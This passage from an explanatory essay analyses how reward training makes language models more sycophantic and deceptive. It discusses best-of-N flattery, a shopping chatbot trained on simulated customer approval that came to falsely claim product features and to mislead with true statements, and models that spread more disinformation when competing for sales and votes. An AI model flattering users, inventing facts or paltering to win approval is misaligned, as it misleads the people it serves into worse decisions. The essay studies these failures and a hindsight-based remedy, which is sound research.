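Since Z is always positive, sycophancy rises exactly when A is greater than C. If β is small, this depends on whether agreeing answers earn a higher reward on average. As β grows, the exponential weights the highest rewards more heavily, so a few agreeing answers with exceptional rewards can determine whether sycophancy rises.

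The same thing can happen with best-of-N selection by a reward model. In this invented example, answers that correct the user earn more than answers that agree, by an average of 0.5 to 0.3:

| Kind of answer | Share of output | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | 70% | 0.5 |
| Agrees plainly | 27% | 0 |
| Agrees with skilful flattery | 3% | 3 |

The share of selected answers that agree with the user's mistake depends on how many the reward model can choose from:

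| Answers to choose from | Share that agree |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 8 | 22% |
| 16 | 39% |
| 32 | 62% |

A set of four answers usually includes a correction, which the reward model scores above plain agreement. A set of 32 will probably also include at least one piece of skilful flattery, which scores higher still. Accuracy therefore rises and then falls as the number of answers grows, as it did in the DeepMind run without a critic, although here the policy itself doesn't change. A developer who tested only small sets of answers would conclude that the reward favoured the truth.

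The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a policy that agrees half the time but only about 0.01 for one that agrees 1% of the time. If the difference in average reward is the same, gentle training will therefore move the second policy about 25 times less. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model is at little risk when it is confident in what it knows, whatever the user believes. The risk is greater when the model is unsure, which is also when a user is most likely to need a correct answer.

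In this theory, optimisation amplifies an existing bias. Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to raters who favour answers that affirm the user's view, a preference the reward model then learns. In their experiments, the rewards for agreement and correction often differed, and the difference predicted which way the policy's behaviour drifted. The condition for more sycophancy held on a substantial share of prompts, but not all.

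One proposal is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward. The penalty is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level, while keeping the trained policy as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce. This could have prevented a rise in sycophancy like GPT-4o's. But agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong, so someone still has to know which beliefs are false. A penalty on all agreement would also discourage the model from telling people when they are right.

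### A sales assistant trained on first impressions

Customers are in a worse position than annotators because they often have to rely on the assistant for the facts. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a marketplace in which a chatbot helped a customer choose among three products. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, but the customer could see at most the prices and had to ask the chatbot for the rest before buying a product or leaving.

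Liang and colleagues trained chatbots, versions of Llama with seven or eight billion parameters, to help customers with shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course. For each of these three settings, they collected 10,000 comparisons of the chatbots' service from another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played the customers. The training therefore used people's predicted approval, not their actual approval.

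They also measured whether the customer had made a good decision. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked what the customer needed, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product scored up to 1, with full marks only for the cheapest suitable one. When the reward depended on the customer's reaction immediately after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while this score fell. In the main marketplace experiment, the score ended below zero, so customers would have done better on average to buy nothing.

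Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, then looked more closely at what these chatbots claimed. For the cheapest product in each scenario, they varied what the chatbot's table showed about the feature that the customer wanted. These are the results for the larger chatbot:

| What the chatbot's table showed | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
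| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

An accurate chatbot would say yes in the first case, admit uncertainty in the second and say no in the third. If the three cases are equally common, the chatbot did this 71% of the time before training and 44% afterwards. A yes also became less reliable for customers. On the same assumption, the table supported 73% of the chatbot's yes answers before training and 39% afterwards, barely more than the 33% it would support if the chatbot always said yes.

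This loss of accuracy is much larger than in Wen and colleagues' experiment, even though the chatbot had the relevant facts in its input. It also helps explain the re-examination of that experiment. In the corrected run, which made the reading policy more accurate, both the policy and the reward model had access to the story. In the marketplace, the policy had access to the facts but the rater did not. So giving a model the information it needs is not enough when the person or model that rewards it cannot check how it uses that information.

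#### Did the chatbot know it was wrong?

To estimate the chatbot's beliefs, *Machine Bullshit* uses the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers when asked a multiple-choice question. The paper's Bullshit Index then compares those probabilities with what the chatbot claimed:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is near 0 when the chatbot's claims closely follow its beliefs or systematically contradict them, and near 1 when claims and beliefs are almost unrelated. Training raised it by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had become less committed to reporting the facts rather than confused about them.

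This is closer to Cotra's worry than anything in Wen and colleagues' experiment. But probabilities on a multiple-choice question are a rough measure of belief. The chatbot also said yes more often in all three situations, including the one where yes was true. That looks more like a general habit of giving good news than a plan to lie whenever a lie would succeed. The habit still misleads customers, but it takes much less skill to learn than such a plan.

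Training also increased paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. For example, a chatbot might mention an investment fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risks. Before training, conversations with paltering had decision scores 0.49 lower than comparable ones without it, and after training the difference was 0.89. A model can therefore do more damage to people's decisions without making more factual errors, and a check that looks only for false statements would miss this.

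The figures for paltering are less reliable than those in the table, because an AI model decided which answers contained it and people rarely agree on such labels. The training, which covered one type of sale, also changed the chatbots' behaviour less outside the marketplace. Paltering rose by about 8% on a separate set of 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, compared with about 58% in the marketplace.

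### Competing for customers, votes and attention

The marketplace chatbot at least earned its reward for service. Advertisers and campaigners want people to buy something or vote for someone, and a vote does not record whether the voter believed a true claim or a false one. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences:

| Setting | What the model gained | What rose with it |
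|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The increases occurred even when El and Zou told the models to stay truthful and grounded in the facts. An instruction in the prompt apparently did little to counter a reward that favoured something else.

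The percentages in the last column are relative increases, so a rise of 188.6% could take disinformation from one post in 100 to about three, or from ten to about 29. They don't prove that the falsehoods caused the extra sales and votes, since a model could have become more persuasive and less careful for separate reasons. Populist rhetoric also isn't necessarily false. And a simulated audience may be easier to fool than a real one, which can look up a claim or hear a rival candidate dispute it. Still, the results fit the other evidence from persuasion training, in which models learned misleading shortcuts when training rewarded only persuasion.

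### Waiting for the consequences

If customers reward false claims because they cannot check them in time, one remedy is to ask for their ratings later. Liang and colleagues tested this in *RLHS* with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The customer talks to the chatbot and makes a choice as before. A model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer wanted, and the customer rates the service only after seeing that outcome.

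One customer wanted 8K resolution, but none of the three televisions had it. The chatbot trained on immediate reactions claimed that two of them did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight admitted that none did. The false answer is more pleasing right after the conversation, but once the customer has seen the television, it is plainly worse than an honest answer that would have saved the money. With hindsight, raters therefore accept false answers less often, and the truth advantage increases.

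The *RLHS* results support this explanation. With hindsight training, satisfaction and the quality of customers' decisions rose together in the marketplace setting, and the decision score ended above zero. Decisions also improved substantially in the restaurant and course settings. Language models had supplied all the ratings during training, but in a separate online study, people also made better choices with the hindsight-trained chatbot and were more satisfied with it.

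Liang and colleagues also tested the marketplace chatbots outside shopping, on TruthfulQA and two other question sets that cover hallucination, sycophancy and privacy. Training with hindsight improved their results, while training on immediate reactions made them worse than the original model. Training on approval had improved InstructGPT's results on TruthfulQA, so it can raise or lower performance on the same test. The models and methods differed too, but one obvious difference is that OpenAI's contractors could often recognise a false answer and the simulated customers could not.

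Hindsight works only for mistakes that the consequences reveal. A customer who sees only the television they bought may never learn that a cheaper one would have been just as good. Liang and colleagues therefore compared partial hindsight, which shows the rater limited information about the outcome, with a version that shows everything. Partial hindsight, the more realistic version, still greatly reduced the gap between satisfaction and good decisions.

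They also argue that the simulation does not have to be accurate. Its mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by making the customer too optimistic. That seems right, but the chatbot can still have an incentive to be wrong. If the simulation consistently overrates a certain brand, the chatbot can win more approval by recommending that brand, because the simulated outcome will look good to customers.

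Hindsight was also easy to use in the marketplace, because the product's features could show definitively how each purchase had turned out. Advice about a career or a long-term investment may take years to prove good or bad, and luck will affect the outcome. A user may never notice any consequence of a false statement about history. In those cases, a later judgment would be no better informed than an immediate one unless somebody checked the answer itself.
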